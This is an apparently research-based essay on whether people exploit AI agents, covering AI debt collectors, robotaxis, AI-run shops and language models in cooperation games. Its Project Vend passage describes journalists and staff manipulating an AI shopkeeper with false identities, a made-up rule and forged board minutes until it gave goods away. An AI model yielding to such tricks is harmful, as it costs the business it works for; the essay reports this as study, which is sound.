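In the randomized trial, the gap peaked at 12 points on day 5, about a quarter of what human callers had collected by then. It fell to 2 points within days of people taking over. After a year, borrowers who had dealt with AI for only four days had still repaid about 1% less than the others. Among borrowers with another payment to come, 60% of those called only by people missed the next one, and the rate was 2.3 points higher for those called first by AI. The difference was still 1.3 points after a year.

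Choi and colleagues checked whether any weak start to debt collection does lasting harm. Borrowers first called on a weekend or by an inexperienced caller also repaid less on the first day, but they caught up within days. This suggests that the lasting harm is particular to AI callers. However, even the least effective human callers collected much more than the AI, so the researchers cannot rule out that an equally ineffective person would have done the same harm.

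### What a promise to an AI is worth

The callers try to get borrowers to promise to pay. In the randomized trial, about 44% of borrowers who answered a first call from the AI promised, some 21 percentage points fewer than with a human caller. Those who promised the AI were also 20 percentage points less likely to have paid by the end of the day than those who promised a person.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much the promises mattered. A first call from a person was 18 points more likely than one from the AI to lead to payment the same day. Borrowers who promised a person were 25 points likelier to pay that day than those who spoke to a person and promised nothing. With the AI, this difference was 13 points. Among borrowers who promised nothing, 6 points more paid after a human call. The gap then has three parts:

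- The AI obtained fewer promises: 21% of borrowers × 13 points, or about 3 points.
- Promises to the AI went with a smaller rise in payment: 65% of borrowers × 12 points, or about 8 points.
- Human callers collected more even without a promise: about 6 points.

These add up to 17 points, close to the measured 18. The second part looks most like a weaker sense of obligation, though some of it comes from how the company recorded promises. A research assistant read 100 calls that the AI had marked as promises and agreed with 84 of them. In another 100 calls marked as having none, the assistant found 5 promises. Correcting for such errors raises the 13 points to about 16, still well short of 25. Human callers could also count a promise to pay by the end of the next day, which should have made their promises look weaker on a same-day measure.

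Persuasion may explain part of the 8 points. The AI classified each borrower's reply into one of seven categories and answered from a script, so it was closer to the scripted agents of the early experiments than to a modern language model. Its calls averaged 28 seconds, 19 seconds shorter than calls from people. A borrower who has talked through the problem with someone may make a promise more sincerely. The human caller who obtained a promise also kept the case until the end of the following day and earned credit for the payment, so the borrower had given their word to a particular person who was likely to ring again. Conversely, borrowers who felt no obligation to a machine may have been less willing to promise anything, which would contribute to the first part of the gap. The trial cannot separate persuasion from obligation, because borrowers who make promises differ from those who don't.

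Borrowers probably knew they were talking to an AI, since its voice was easy to recognise as synthetic, although the sample script opens by asking for the borrower by name. Calls from the AI were about as likely as human calls to end within ten seconds, so borrowers did not simply hang up on it. But the company never varied what borrowers were told about the caller, so the study measures the combined effect of the AI's label and its limited conversation.

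Choi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that did vary the label. Luo and colleagues (2019) found that an AI caller sold loan renewals as well as proficient salespeople did, but its success rate fell by 80% if it disclosed at the start that it was an AI. The caller was equally skilled in both cases, so the disclosure caused the drop. But customers broke no obligation by turning down the offer, and those who learned about the AI may have wanted to end the call.

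### Lying to a machine

People may keep their word to a human caller because they don't want to let that person down or be seen breaking it. Experiments on cheating separate these motives better, because the person who hears the lie loses nothing by it. In *Honesty in the digital age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche ran two experiments with 848 participants in all. According to the University of Michigan School of Information, where Cohn works, participants flipped a coin and reported the results, which determined a cash prize. Some reported to a person by video call or chat, and others to an automated bot.

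Maréchal and colleagues could not see the coins, but they knew what honest reports would look like on average. Someone who flips a coin ten times will get nine or ten successes only about 1% of the time, so a group with many such reports must include liars. They estimate that 9% of participants cheated when reporting to a person and 22% when reporting to the bot. Reports of nine or ten successes were more than three times as common with the bot. Giving the bot human features made no difference. They conclude that human presence limits dishonesty.

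This fits the evidence from dictator games that people give more when somebody can see them. It also suggests why an American in the trust game might keep all the money when playing with an AI and feel little guilt, even if they cared just as much about the money reaching somebody. The cheating experiments resemble a customer falsely telling an automated agent that a parcel never arrived, where the agent cannot see the doorstep and no employee hears the lie.

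A company that compares false claims made to its chatbot with those made to its staff could easily overestimate how much dealing with a machine makes people lie. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that dishonest people prefer to deal with a machine when they have the choice. Suppose that 20 of 100 customers would make a false claim to either. If 15 of those 20 use the chatbot, along with 40 of the 80 honest customers, then 27% of the chatbot's claims are false, compared with 11% of the claims made to staff, even though no customer's honesty depended on whether they dealt with a person or a machine. Randomly assigning customers to the chatbot or to staff would remove the problem.

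The penalty for lying can also affect honesty more than whether a person or a machine is listening. In the die-roll experiment in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, participants earned more by reporting higher numbers but risked a check that could expose a lie and lead to punishment. When the rules of the check were transparent, participants did not cheat significantly more with a machine checking than with a person. Other researchers have found that people cheat less in front of a robot or a digital avatar that signals awareness of the situation than when they are alone, even if the robot or avatar cannot intervene. An automated refund system that tells customers how it verifies claims may therefore face little more dishonesty than a person would.

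### Cutting in front of a robotaxi

In chicken, whether it pays to push on depends on how bad a collision is. Let g be what a driver gains by pushing on if the other driver yields, and c what the driver loses if neither yields, both compared with giving way. If p is the chance that the other will yield, pushing on pays when

p × g > (1 − p) × c, which means p > c / (g + c)

In the laboratory version g was 30 points and c was 20, so the threshold was 0.4. A real collision is far worse than losing the few seconds a driver saves by cutting in. If c is 1,000 times g, pushing on is worthwhile only when p is above 0.999. A driver who thinks that 99 in 100 people would brake in time, but that 9,999 in 10,000 automated cars would, does better to cut in front of the automated car and wait for the person, even with no prejudice against machines and no particular wish to exploit them. On the road, small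 differences in how reliable people think a car is can therefore produce large differences in how they treat it. Participants in the laboratory games expected the AI to yield about as often as a person, so there was no such difference in perceived reliability.

Driving experiments suggest that people's beliefs about how an AI will behave affect how they treat it. *In the driver's mind* (2024) reports that in two studies, drivers who had been told how automated cars would behave accepted shorter gaps at junctions without traffic lights when the approaching car was automated. Studies that gave participants no such information found no significant difference, and neither did the paper's own experiment, in which people decided whether to overtake with a car coming toward them. These results come close to the missing test of whether people exploit AI more once they learn that it is always benevolent.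 But the comparison is between different studies, and a single experiment that told only some of its drivers about the car would be more convincing.

Traffic records show how people drive when nobody has briefed them. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, used 25,906 recordings made by cars of the robotaxi company Waymo. Each recording lasts about nine seconds and tracks the Waymo and the vehicles around it. The researchers extracted every case in which a human driver changed lanes closely in front of the Waymo or another human-driven vehicle nearby, and measured the gap between the two vehicles at the moment the driver moved across.

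| | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median gap at similar speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |

Drivers left about two metres less space in front of a Waymo, and a similar difference remained when Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cases with similar speeds. This is a small effect by the usual conventions (0.22 standard deviations). The most dangerous gaps, under 5 metres, were rarer in front of the Waymo, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that drivers feel free to do what they like to a machine.

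Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may deliberately exploit a car that will give way, or may have learned, perhaps without noticing, that it brakes smoothly and that a shorter gap in front of it is safe. As evidence of exploitation, they cite the speed of cars cutting in front of a Waymo, which were a median 6.9 km/h faster than it, compared with 3.8 km/h when the car behind was human-driven. But a car that is ahead and travelling faster is pulling away, so a shorter gap is less dangerous and does not require the car behind to give way. The speed difference is at least as consistent with ordinary, careful merging.

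The figures are also inconsistent. In front of a Waymo, the median smallest distance during the whole manoeuvre is 12.1 metres, which is larger than the median gap at one moment within it. Until the researchers explain this, the two-metre difference is best treated as provisional. Another difficulty is that a Waymo measures the gap in front of itself at close range but measures the gaps between other cars from a distance and at an angle.

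*Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) reviews several studies which found that human drivers follow automated cars more closely than they follow other people. It also cites a critique that attributes some of these results to biased observation in the data automated cars collect, and to differences among drivers and in how the automated cars drive. Following distance is a poor measure of exploitation, because a driver who stays close behind a car gains little at its expense and may trust it not to brake without reason. Following closely is more like the first move in a trust game, where Americans treated the AI and people alike.

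Rahmani and colleagues analyzed Waymo and Lyft recordings from junctions without traffic lights and found that automated cars kept larger safety margins than people did. Human drivers behaved more consistently toward the automated cars than toward one another. The researchers warn that the cars' caution can surprise people and create danger that would not be the other drivers' fault.

### When the car stops giving way

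Some drivers say they take advantage of the cars. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* reports on a TikTok video by Riley Rojas, who goes ahead of Waymos at stop signs even when it is not her turn. She explains, "I know that automatic car is gonna stop". This is exploitation by the definition used in the games, since she expects the car to yield. Her explanation also matches the arithmetic above, because it depends on her certainty that the car will stop. One video doesn't show how many drivers do this, and people who post about their driving may exaggerate.

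The car's side of the game has changed since the early days of the service. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, saying the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". San Francisco residents told Bindley about cars that accelerated as soon as a pedestrian had cleared the bumper and squeezed past obstacles more closely than a person would. A car that once waited behind a parked delivery truck will now cross a double yellow line to get around it.

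Ludwick said Waymo made the change because overly passive cars disrupt traffic and because the company could not otherwise expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. He did not say that other drivers had been exploiting the cars, which is the reporter's comparison. The change still alters the game, because a driver at a stop sign who used to be sure that the Waymo would wait now has some reason for doubt. A collision is so harmful that a little doubt should be enough to make a self-interested driver wait. Waymo could get this effect without making its cars any less safe if drivers merely believed that the cars might go first.

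A change like this also makes the traffic studies out of date. Rahmani and colleagues used an April 2024 version of the Waymo recordings, well before Bindley's report. If Alhuraish and colleagues used recordings of a similar age, the drivers they studied met the more cautious cars. Repeating the measurement on recent recordings would show whether drivers now leave more room. It would also be fairly good evidence on exploitation, because the cars' behaviour changed while their label stayed the same.

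### What crash records leave out

Crash reports are the most detailed public records of how others drive around robotaxis. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those, the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or red light.

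These collisions don't count as exploitation. A driver who runs into a stationary car at a red light gains nothing and was probably not paying attention. In a few other cases, the Waymo may have contributed by braking unnecessarily. Only one of the 78 looks deliberate. An SUV cut off a Waymo, reversed into it when it stopped, then pulled forward and reversed into it again. This was hostile, but it cost the driver money too, so it isn't exploitation in the sense used in the games either.

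The high share of rear-end crashes is also what one would expect if drivers treated Waymos like any other car. Suppose that over the same distance ordinary cars were also hit from behind 48 times, but had 300 other serious crashes, many of them their own drivers' fault. Rear-end crashes would then make up 14% of their total. If Waymos avoided nine tenths of the other crashes, they would have 30 of them, and rear-end crashes would make up 62% of their total, even though other drivers hit them from behind no more often. To tell whether drivers treat Waymos differently, one would need the number of rear-end crashes per million miles for both kinds of car on the same streets.

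Crash reports would miss most exploitation of self-driving cars. If someone cuts in front of a Waymo and it brakes in time, there is no crash to report. As in the game of chicken, a crash happens only when neither side yields, so the reports leave out the drivers who exploit the cars most successfully.

### An AI shopkeeper and its customers

*Project Vend*, published by the AI company Anthropic, describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office where staff could talk an AI into giving them things. Anthropic set up the shop in 2025 with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems. A version of the language model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the chat application Slack. People from Andon Labs did the physical work.

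Staff talked Claudius into issuing many discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee asked whether a 25% staff discount made sense for a shop whose customers were nearly all staff, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The shop lost money, but customers' bargaining was only one cause. The largest fall in the shop's value came after Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below cost without research. Claudius also passed up easy profits, such as an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online.

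These customers were unusual. Anthropic writes that its employees tried to get Claudius to misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. They know a great deal about how language models fail, and the money they were taking belonged to their employer, which had set up the shop as an experiment. Under those conditions, persuading Claudius to part with a tungsten cube was mainly solving a puzzle.

The second phase used newer models and better tools. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half after the company added a second AI agent as the shopkeeper's manager. But the manager tripled refunds and doubled store credit, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic gives the manager less credit than it gives better instructions and procedures that made Claudius check costs before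 quoting a price. It also says that staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals, though largely because they had moved on to other tricks. One employee got elected as chief executive. The fall in discounts therefore reflects both a firmer shopkeeper and less interested customers, and the figures cannot separate the two.

When testing by its own staff slowed down, Anthropic handed the shopkeeper to the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished, the bot kept to its rules while only a few colleagues could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine. Another accused it of breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods. It cut all its prices to zero, and the bot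 ended up more than $1,000 in the red. A newer version, with the AI manager in place, held out until a journalist produced forged board minutes that suspended all sales for profit.

In the closest laboratory game, the British ultimatum game, participants bargained only slightly harder with ChatGPT than with a person, but they could not argue with the machine or forge a document. The journalists in the newsroom could do both, they had an audience of colleagues, and the owner had invited them to break the system. Haggling is normal in many shops and exploits nobody, whereas forging a document is the kind of lie the coin-flip experiments measured. The newsroom episode is best read as a case report of what a determined and amused group can get out of an agent built to be helpful. It does not establish how often ordinary customers would try the same, or how these journalists would have treated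 a newly hired shop assistant.

Within a year, the office experiment grew into AI-run stores and cafes, and Andon Labs now has shops open to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). One of them is Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. A reporter who visited in April found many candles and no price tags (The Star, 2026, *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?*). Customers speak to Luna by phone, and Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes human attendants who greet them and restock the shelves. When a reporter asked for a discount on a candle, Luna replied, "Sorry, no freebies, even for first-timers" (NBC News, 2026).

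One refusal does not show that the agent has become hard to exploit, and a reporter's polite request is a much weaker test than a forged board resolution. But the shop has customers who came to buy something and pay with their own money, so its records of who asked for what, and how often the agent gave way, would be better evidence on exploitation than anything from the two offices.

### Habit, law, bystanders and companies

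Unlike participants in a one-shot game, people in these settings mostly deal with the AI repeatedly, and the effect of that varies. Anthropic's staff lost interest in outwitting the shopkeeper after some months, and the company says an AI-run shop in the office had come to seem normal. But among the Chinese borrowers, a few days of AI calls were still associated with more missed payments a year later. Drivers bring habits from years of dealing with human drivers, and may treat a robotaxi like any other car simply because they have not thought about it.

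The law limits how much anyone can exploit an AI system. Chinese borrowers who stay behind on a loan for 90 days acquire a bad credit record, and those who defy a court judgment can lose the right to travel by plane. These penalties are the same whether a person or an AI made the calls, which probably helps to explain why repayment differed so much in the first days and so little after people took over the calls. The law can also treat machines differently. Bindley reports that when police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they could not ticket a car with no driver, though California was about to change this. Robotaxis also carry cameras, so a driver who cuts one off leaves more evidence than one who cuts off a person.

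The Chinese lender asks each borrower for two emergency contacts, usually parents or colleagues, and its human callers rang these contacts more often than the AI did. In April 2022 the company stopped all calls to these contacts before the fifth day. The gap in repayment through day 4 between human and AI callers then fell from 13.3 points to 9.4. Part of what had looked like a reaction to AI was therefore probably embarrassment in front of relatives, but most of the gap remained when neither kind of caller could involve anyone else.

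Companies also decide where people will meet an AI and change it when it does badly. The lender used six versions of its AI caller during the period Choi and colleagues studied. The best upgrade raised repayment over the first five days by 3 points, or about 8%, but human callers then collected less from the remaining debts, and the lasting gap did not shrink measurably. The company sends its smallest debts to AI because the sums hardly justify a person's wages. People called by an AI therefore owe less on average than people called by a human, so a simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading. Once Choi and colleagues subtracted those wages, the difference between AI and human callers on small debts was no longer significant after about eight months. A company may therefore keep using a machine despite a real machine penalty.

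Choi and colleagues avoided this because the company assigned callers at random or by a fixed rule. None of the evidence about robotaxis or shops has a matched human group. Waymo could create one by sending human-driven cars along the same routes at the same hours, with the same sensors, and counting how often others cut in. But if the human drivers were less cautious than the software, the comparison could not separate the effect of the label from the effect of the driving.

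Some studies of how drivers treat automated cars use a Wizard of Oz design, in which a hidden person drives a car that looks automated. Rahmani and colleagues describe a Dutch field experiment of this type, which found that drivers may exploit automated cars by merging abruptly in front of them. Another team doubted this and argued that drivers react more to their own opinion of the technology than to how the car drives. In that team's work, only people who already believed in automated cars followed them more closely. If that is right, average behaviour on a city's streets will shift as drivers change their minds about automated cars, even if the cars stay the same.

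## Forecasting conduct toward more capable agents

People may treat AI systems differently as their opinions of the systems change, and the systems change too. Waymo, for example, made its cars more assertive. Anyone forecasting how people will treat a more capable agent therefore has to estimate what people will believe about the agent, how they will act on those beliefs, how the agent will behave, and what consequences people will face for exploiting it. The 2021 games measured only the first two, because the agent copied human players and nobody played with it twice.

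### A forecast from the 2021 figures

In the American prisoner's dilemma that Karpus and colleagues ran, 53.8% of the participants who expected the AI to cooperate did so themselves, compared with 16.3% of the others. If b is the share of people who expect cooperation, then

share who cooperate = b × 53.8% + (1 − b) × 16.3%

In the experiment, b was 51%, which gives the observed 36%. If more capable agents acquire a reputation for hard bargaining and b falls to 30%, the forecast is 0.30 × 53.8% + 0.70 × 16.3%, or about 28%. Changes in beliefs alone could not move the forecast below 16% or above 54%.

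The published counts allow the same calculation for the other games, except for the second player in the trust game, who already knows what the first player did.

| Game | Expected the AI to cooperate | Of these, cooperated | Of the rest, cooperated | Cooperated overall | Forecast if 30% expect cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 55% | 86% | 67% | 78% | 73% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 51% | 54% | 16% | 36% | 28% |
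| Chicken | 70% | 57% | 53% | 56% | 54% |
| Stag hunt | 79% | 91% | 38% | 80% | 54% |

The forecast for the stag hunt drops by 26 points but barely changes in chicken, because people who expect the AI to keep going have a reason to yield. A loss of trust in AI could therefore seriously damage joint projects but make little difference when a person and an AI meet on a narrowed road.

These forecasts are rough. Sampling error alone gives the 28% forecast for the prisoner's dilemma a range of about 19% to 36%. The calculation also assumes that optimists who lose faith in the AI will behave like people who never had any. But participants formed their own expectations, and cooperative people tend to expect cooperation from others, a problem that a larger sample would not fix. If half of the difference between the two groups comes from the people in them rather than their expectations, the forecast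 rises to 32%. Researchers could check this by randomly assigning people to agents with different, truthfully stated rates of cooperation.

Agents may also adapt to people. Karpus and colleagues warn that machines that learn from their own encounters could come to expect less cooperation and offer less in return. If each new agent cooperated as often as people cooperated with the last one, and the share of people expecting cooperation fell to match, people's cooperation with agents in the prisoner's dilemma would drop from 36% to 30%, then 27%, and settle at about 26%. By the same calculation, cooperation between people would fall to 37% and settle there, so the machine penalty would be 11 points, close to the original 13.

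### What a more capable agent could change

This assumes that how people act on a given belief stays the same, but it already differs between groups. Karpus and colleagues found that 70% of Japanese participants who expected the AI to cooperate did so themselves. The overall figures imply that about 19% of the others cooperated. If 30% of Japanese participants expected cooperation, the forecast cooperation rate would be about 34%, compared with 28% for Americans. In the prisoner's dilemma that followed Mutzner and colleagues' group game, nearly half of the participants expected cooperation and cooperated, while 10% to 20% expected it and defected. More than two thirds of those who expected cooperation therefore cooperated, a higher rate than among Americans who expected it, even though many of them believed their partner was an AI.

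A more capable agent could also remember how people treated it. Exploiting a cooperative partner in the 2021 prisoner's dilemma earns a person an extra 30 points. If the agent then refuses to cooperate with that person again, they earn 30 points instead of 70 in each later meeting. Let d be the chance, after each meeting, that there will be another. The exploiter loses an average of 40 × d/(1 − d) points in later meetings, which is less than the 30 gained only if d is below 3/7, or about 0.43. Agents that share their records with one another would raise d, because a meeting with any of them would count as another meeting. Memory might therefore stop a purely selfish person from exploiting an agent they would otherwise exploit every time.

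An agent might retaliate with more than a refusal, by charging a fee, reporting a false claim or warning other sellers. That should deter exploitation, though people may dislike the agent for it and stop dealing with it where they can.

People have another reason not to exploit an agent when it bargains for someone who would lose money, and a capable agent can tell a customer who that is. But companies' agents already act for someone, and the Chinese borrowers still repaid less when an AI called than when a person did.

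Some agents may also seem to have interests of their own. An agent that explains what it gave up to cooperate, and why, might seem less like it is merely following its programming. If optimists came to treat the AI as they treat a person, 71% of them would cooperate. But with only 30% of people optimistic, overall cooperation would be 33%, still lower than in 2019, because greater consideration for the agent would not make up for that much lost trust.

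People may also believe that a capable agent can predict what they will do. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports experiments with two boxes, one holding a guaranteed $1 and the other filled according to an earlier prediction of the participant's choice. People gave up the guaranteed dollar more often when they thought an AI had made the prediction than when a random system had. Suppose someone in a prisoner's dilemma believes that the agent predicts their move correctly with probability a and plays the move it predicts. To them, cooperating appears to be worth 70a points and defecting 100(1 − a) + 30a, so cooperating looks better when a is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Some people evidently reason this way, which matters for a forecast of what people do, even though a game theorist would object that the participant's choice cannot influence an agent that has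 already chosen.

Beliefs about AI can also be mistaken. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices of language models in problems about risk, patience and sharing money. Those who agreed that AI makes decisions similar to those of humans were about 8% more accurate in predicting OpenAI's GPT-4o. This association was weaker for the two smallest of the four models tested, so an assumption that helps people predict one system may fail for another.

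### How the models themselves play

Language models differ widely in how much they cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models from seven developers played 38 games against one another and against fixed strategies. The standard deviation across models was only 6% of the average for coordination and 11% for strategic depth (how many steps ahead a player reasons). But in the cooperation games, which included several prisoner's dilemmas, the models' share of cooperative choices ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%.

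The next table shows three of the models. Its last two columns estimate what a person would earn per round in the version of the game where each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. The estimates are rough because the response rates pool several games.

| Model | Cooperates after partner cooperates | Cooperates after partner defects | Cooperates in last of ten rounds | Points from always cooperating | Points from always defecting |
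|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 92.8% | 4.5% | 57% | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 3% | 0.1 | 1.0 |

A selfish person should cooperate with the first two models in every round but the last, and never with the third. Someone who learned to deal with AI by playing GPT-5 Nano would defect against Claude and earn less than half of the available payoff. Defecting against GPT-5 Nano is self-protection, and a researcher who counted it as a machine penalty would be wrong about the motive.

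Cooperation also changed between model generations. Among OpenAI's Mini models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 and 6.3% for GPT-5. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for 2.5 and 56.8% for 3. Affonso describes the OpenAI decline as 33-fold, but that figure compares GPT-4o Mini with the even smaller GPT-5 Nano. Affonso also writes that a company moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would find that the new model defects 33 times more often, but by the paper's own figures, defection rose only from about 50% to 94%. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

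Comparisons between large and small models are less reliable. The nine largest models played only against fixed strategies, with a single trial for each combination, while the smaller ones also played one another. A model that reciprocates will cooperate less if many of its partners usually defect, so some of the difference between sizes may come from the different partners they faced.

In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared two generations of AI models. The older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) answer at once, while the newer ones (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) are reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering. Each model played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a scripted partner that had a good, bad or unknown reputation, played generously or extortionately,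 and showed a facial expression after each round.

The older models' average cooperation ranged from 43% for GPT-4o to 57% for Claude 3.5, and the newer models' from 52% to 57%. The newer models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. They mostly ignored the faces, which had shifted the older models' cooperation by about 11 points. De Melo and colleagues also tried a harmony game, in which cooperating is the best choice whatever the partner does. The newer models always cooperated in this game, but the older ones cooperated only about 60% of the time.

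The newer models still differed against a generous partner in the last round, when nobody could retaliate. Claude 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, and otherwise its choice depended partly on the partner's expression. Someone who knew which model they faced would know whether to expect it to defect at the end, and whether they could safely defect themselves.

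De Melo and colleagues caution that the two generations of models differ in training data, size and safety training as well as in reasoning. They also asked the newer models to explain every decision, but left explanations out of the older models' main runs because asking for them can change behaviour. The comparison therefore shows that the generations play differently, but not that reasoning is the cause.

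Affonso found large differences between models, while de Melo and colleagues found similar average cooperation among new ones. These findings may be compatible, because de Melo and colleagues tested one leading model from each of three companies against identical partners, and Affonso included small, cheap models, which companies are likely to choose for routine customer service. How people treat "AI" may therefore depend heavily on which model a company can afford to run.

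The same model can also behave differently in different games. GPT-5.2 betrayed generous partners in the last round of games with a known final round, but seldom defected first in the open-ended games that Anwar and Georgalos ran. They first circulated their results in March 2026, and OpenAI had replaced GPT-5.2 by the end of the year. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, was already using GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in November. Finding out how people would treat those models in the same game would require a new experiment.

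### Forecasts that researchers have checked

Researchers have occasionally published a forecast of how people will play and then tested it. *Cognitive Model of Trust Dynamics Predicts Human Behavior* (Collins, Juvina and Gluck, 2016) used a computer simulation of a human player to predict play in repeated games of chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. The simulated player remembers what happened in similar situations, guesses the partner's next move and learns which choices work well. It also keeps two running scores, one that rises when the partner proves trustworthy and another that rises when both sides keep defecting and one of them needs to make a cooperative gesture. If the first score is positive, the simulated player learns to seek a good result for both players. If only the second is positive, it learns to rebuild trust by helping the partner. If neither is positive, it tries to beat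 the partner.

Collins and colleagues had fitted this model to an earlier experiment between people. In April 2015, they posted its predictions for 16 new conditions before comparing them with the choices of 320 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker played two games of 50 rounds against a scripted agent. The conditions varied the order of the games, the agent's strategy and how often it cooperated or defected at random.

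The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes was 0.66, compared with 0.87 on the data used to fit the model. Predictions of the share of players reaching a given outcome in a given round were typically off by 19 percentage points. Some of that error is due to chance, since each condition had only 20 people. Five versions of the model without the trust scores did worse overall, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.50, although the version that pursued only its own points beat the full model in four conditions.

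The correlations varied widely around the average. In the four conditions where the agent was exploitative and often defected at random, they were between 0.86 and 0.96, probably because most people stop cooperating with such a partner. In three conditions that began with chicken and had a trustworthy agent, they were about zero. Collins and colleagues suspect that the difference in payment was the cause. The earlier participants had received a fixed sum, while the new ones earned more if they scored more, and both players lose heavily in chicken if neither yields. If that is right, a seemingly minor change in payment was enough to make the forecast fail in those three conditions.

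The model also failed to predict that people would carry a habit from one game to the next. When the agent played tit for tat with some random defections, people reached mutual cooperation in 30% of prisoner's dilemma rounds if they had played chicken first, compared with 16% if they had not. The model had predicted that playing chicken first would lower the rate from 11% to 3%.

All participants read that their partner was another worker. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model fitted to play between people can predict some play against a program, but it does not test how people treat a partner they know is a machine.

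In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, Jiang and Wang (2026) examined 113 works on AI systems that model other people or agents. They looked for experiments in which a system or researcher chose an action, a real person responded, and the researchers scored an explicit forecast of that response. Only two works did this in their main evaluation. One predicted how learners would respond to the next step of an educational game, and the other predicted how much people would trust a robot after watching it succeed or fail. Jiang and Wang checked every experiment in the 25 works on language models and found none that qualified. They note that their search may have missed relevant studies, and they found both qualifying works only in a late, targeted search.

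Forecasts of other experiments have been surprisingly accurate. Vivalt gave language models the registered plans of economics studies and compared their forecasts with results that appeared after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's average error was 0.098 standard deviations. If half of people cooperate, that is about 5 percentage points, small enough to be useful for predicting a 13-point gap. Its squared error was about 47% lower than if it had always predicted no effect, and 29% lower than the older GPT-5.1's. These results don't show that the models could forecast how people treat AI systems, which change every few months, but researchers could easily ask them to try.

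Results from outside the laboratory are harder to predict. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the results of survey experiments but low correlations with those of field experiments. Human experts also did poorly in *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), which asked 15 practitioners to predict the outcomes of 50 real A/B tests, in which a company compares two versions of something such as a web page. They were right 48.5% of the time, and they agreed with one another so often that their 15 opinions were equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Unanimous agreement among specialists that people will exploit the next generation of agents would therefore be weak evidence.

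### Planning by direction

Some would argue that planners need to know only the direction of the effect, which is already known. In games, American, British and Spanish participants exploited machines more than they exploited people. Outside games, people lied more to a bot and broke more promises to an AI caller than they did with humans. These studies used different tasks, populations and technologies, so a single flaw is unlikely to explain all the results. The proposed cause, that people feel less guilt toward a machine, does not obviously depend on how capable the machine is. A company that expects some exploitation can already limit refunds, keep records and check claims, without waiting for an exact figure that would arrive after the product has changed.

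The opposing view is that even the direction of the effect depends on too many details to forecast. People did not clearly cooperate less with AI in Japan or in groups that could both reward and punish, while Britons playing with ChatGPT mainly mistrusted it, which calls for a different remedy. Of the agents that Wang and colleagues tested, only the fair one drew as much cooperation as a person did. A forecaster would have to know which kind of agent a company intends to build, and an agent designed to resist exploitation may provoke the selfishness that the design was meant to prevent.

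The first view is better supported when a person in a Western country deals once and anonymously with a machine that has already cooperated, and sees nobody who would lose if they exploited it. This situation is fairly common, and it is sensible to plan for more exploitation in it than a human employee would meet. This evidence alone justifies precautions that honest customers hardly notice, such as verifying claims. The second view is more convincing for agents that hold a conversation, remember their customers and visibly act for somebody. Most of the experiments deliberately removed those features, and the few that restored some of them found smaller gaps or none.

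### A test that could decide between them

Jiang and Wang propose an experiment that provides a starting point. An assistant negotiates with a person, and at one turn a coin toss decides which of two prepared messages it sends. One message concedes an item, and the other repeats the assistant's offer with a reason. Before the toss, three predictors record the chance that the person will accept. One uses only the conversation so far, another uses only the message, and the third uses both. Jiang and Wang score each with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for acceptance, 0 for refusal). The third predictor passes only if it clearly beats the other two.

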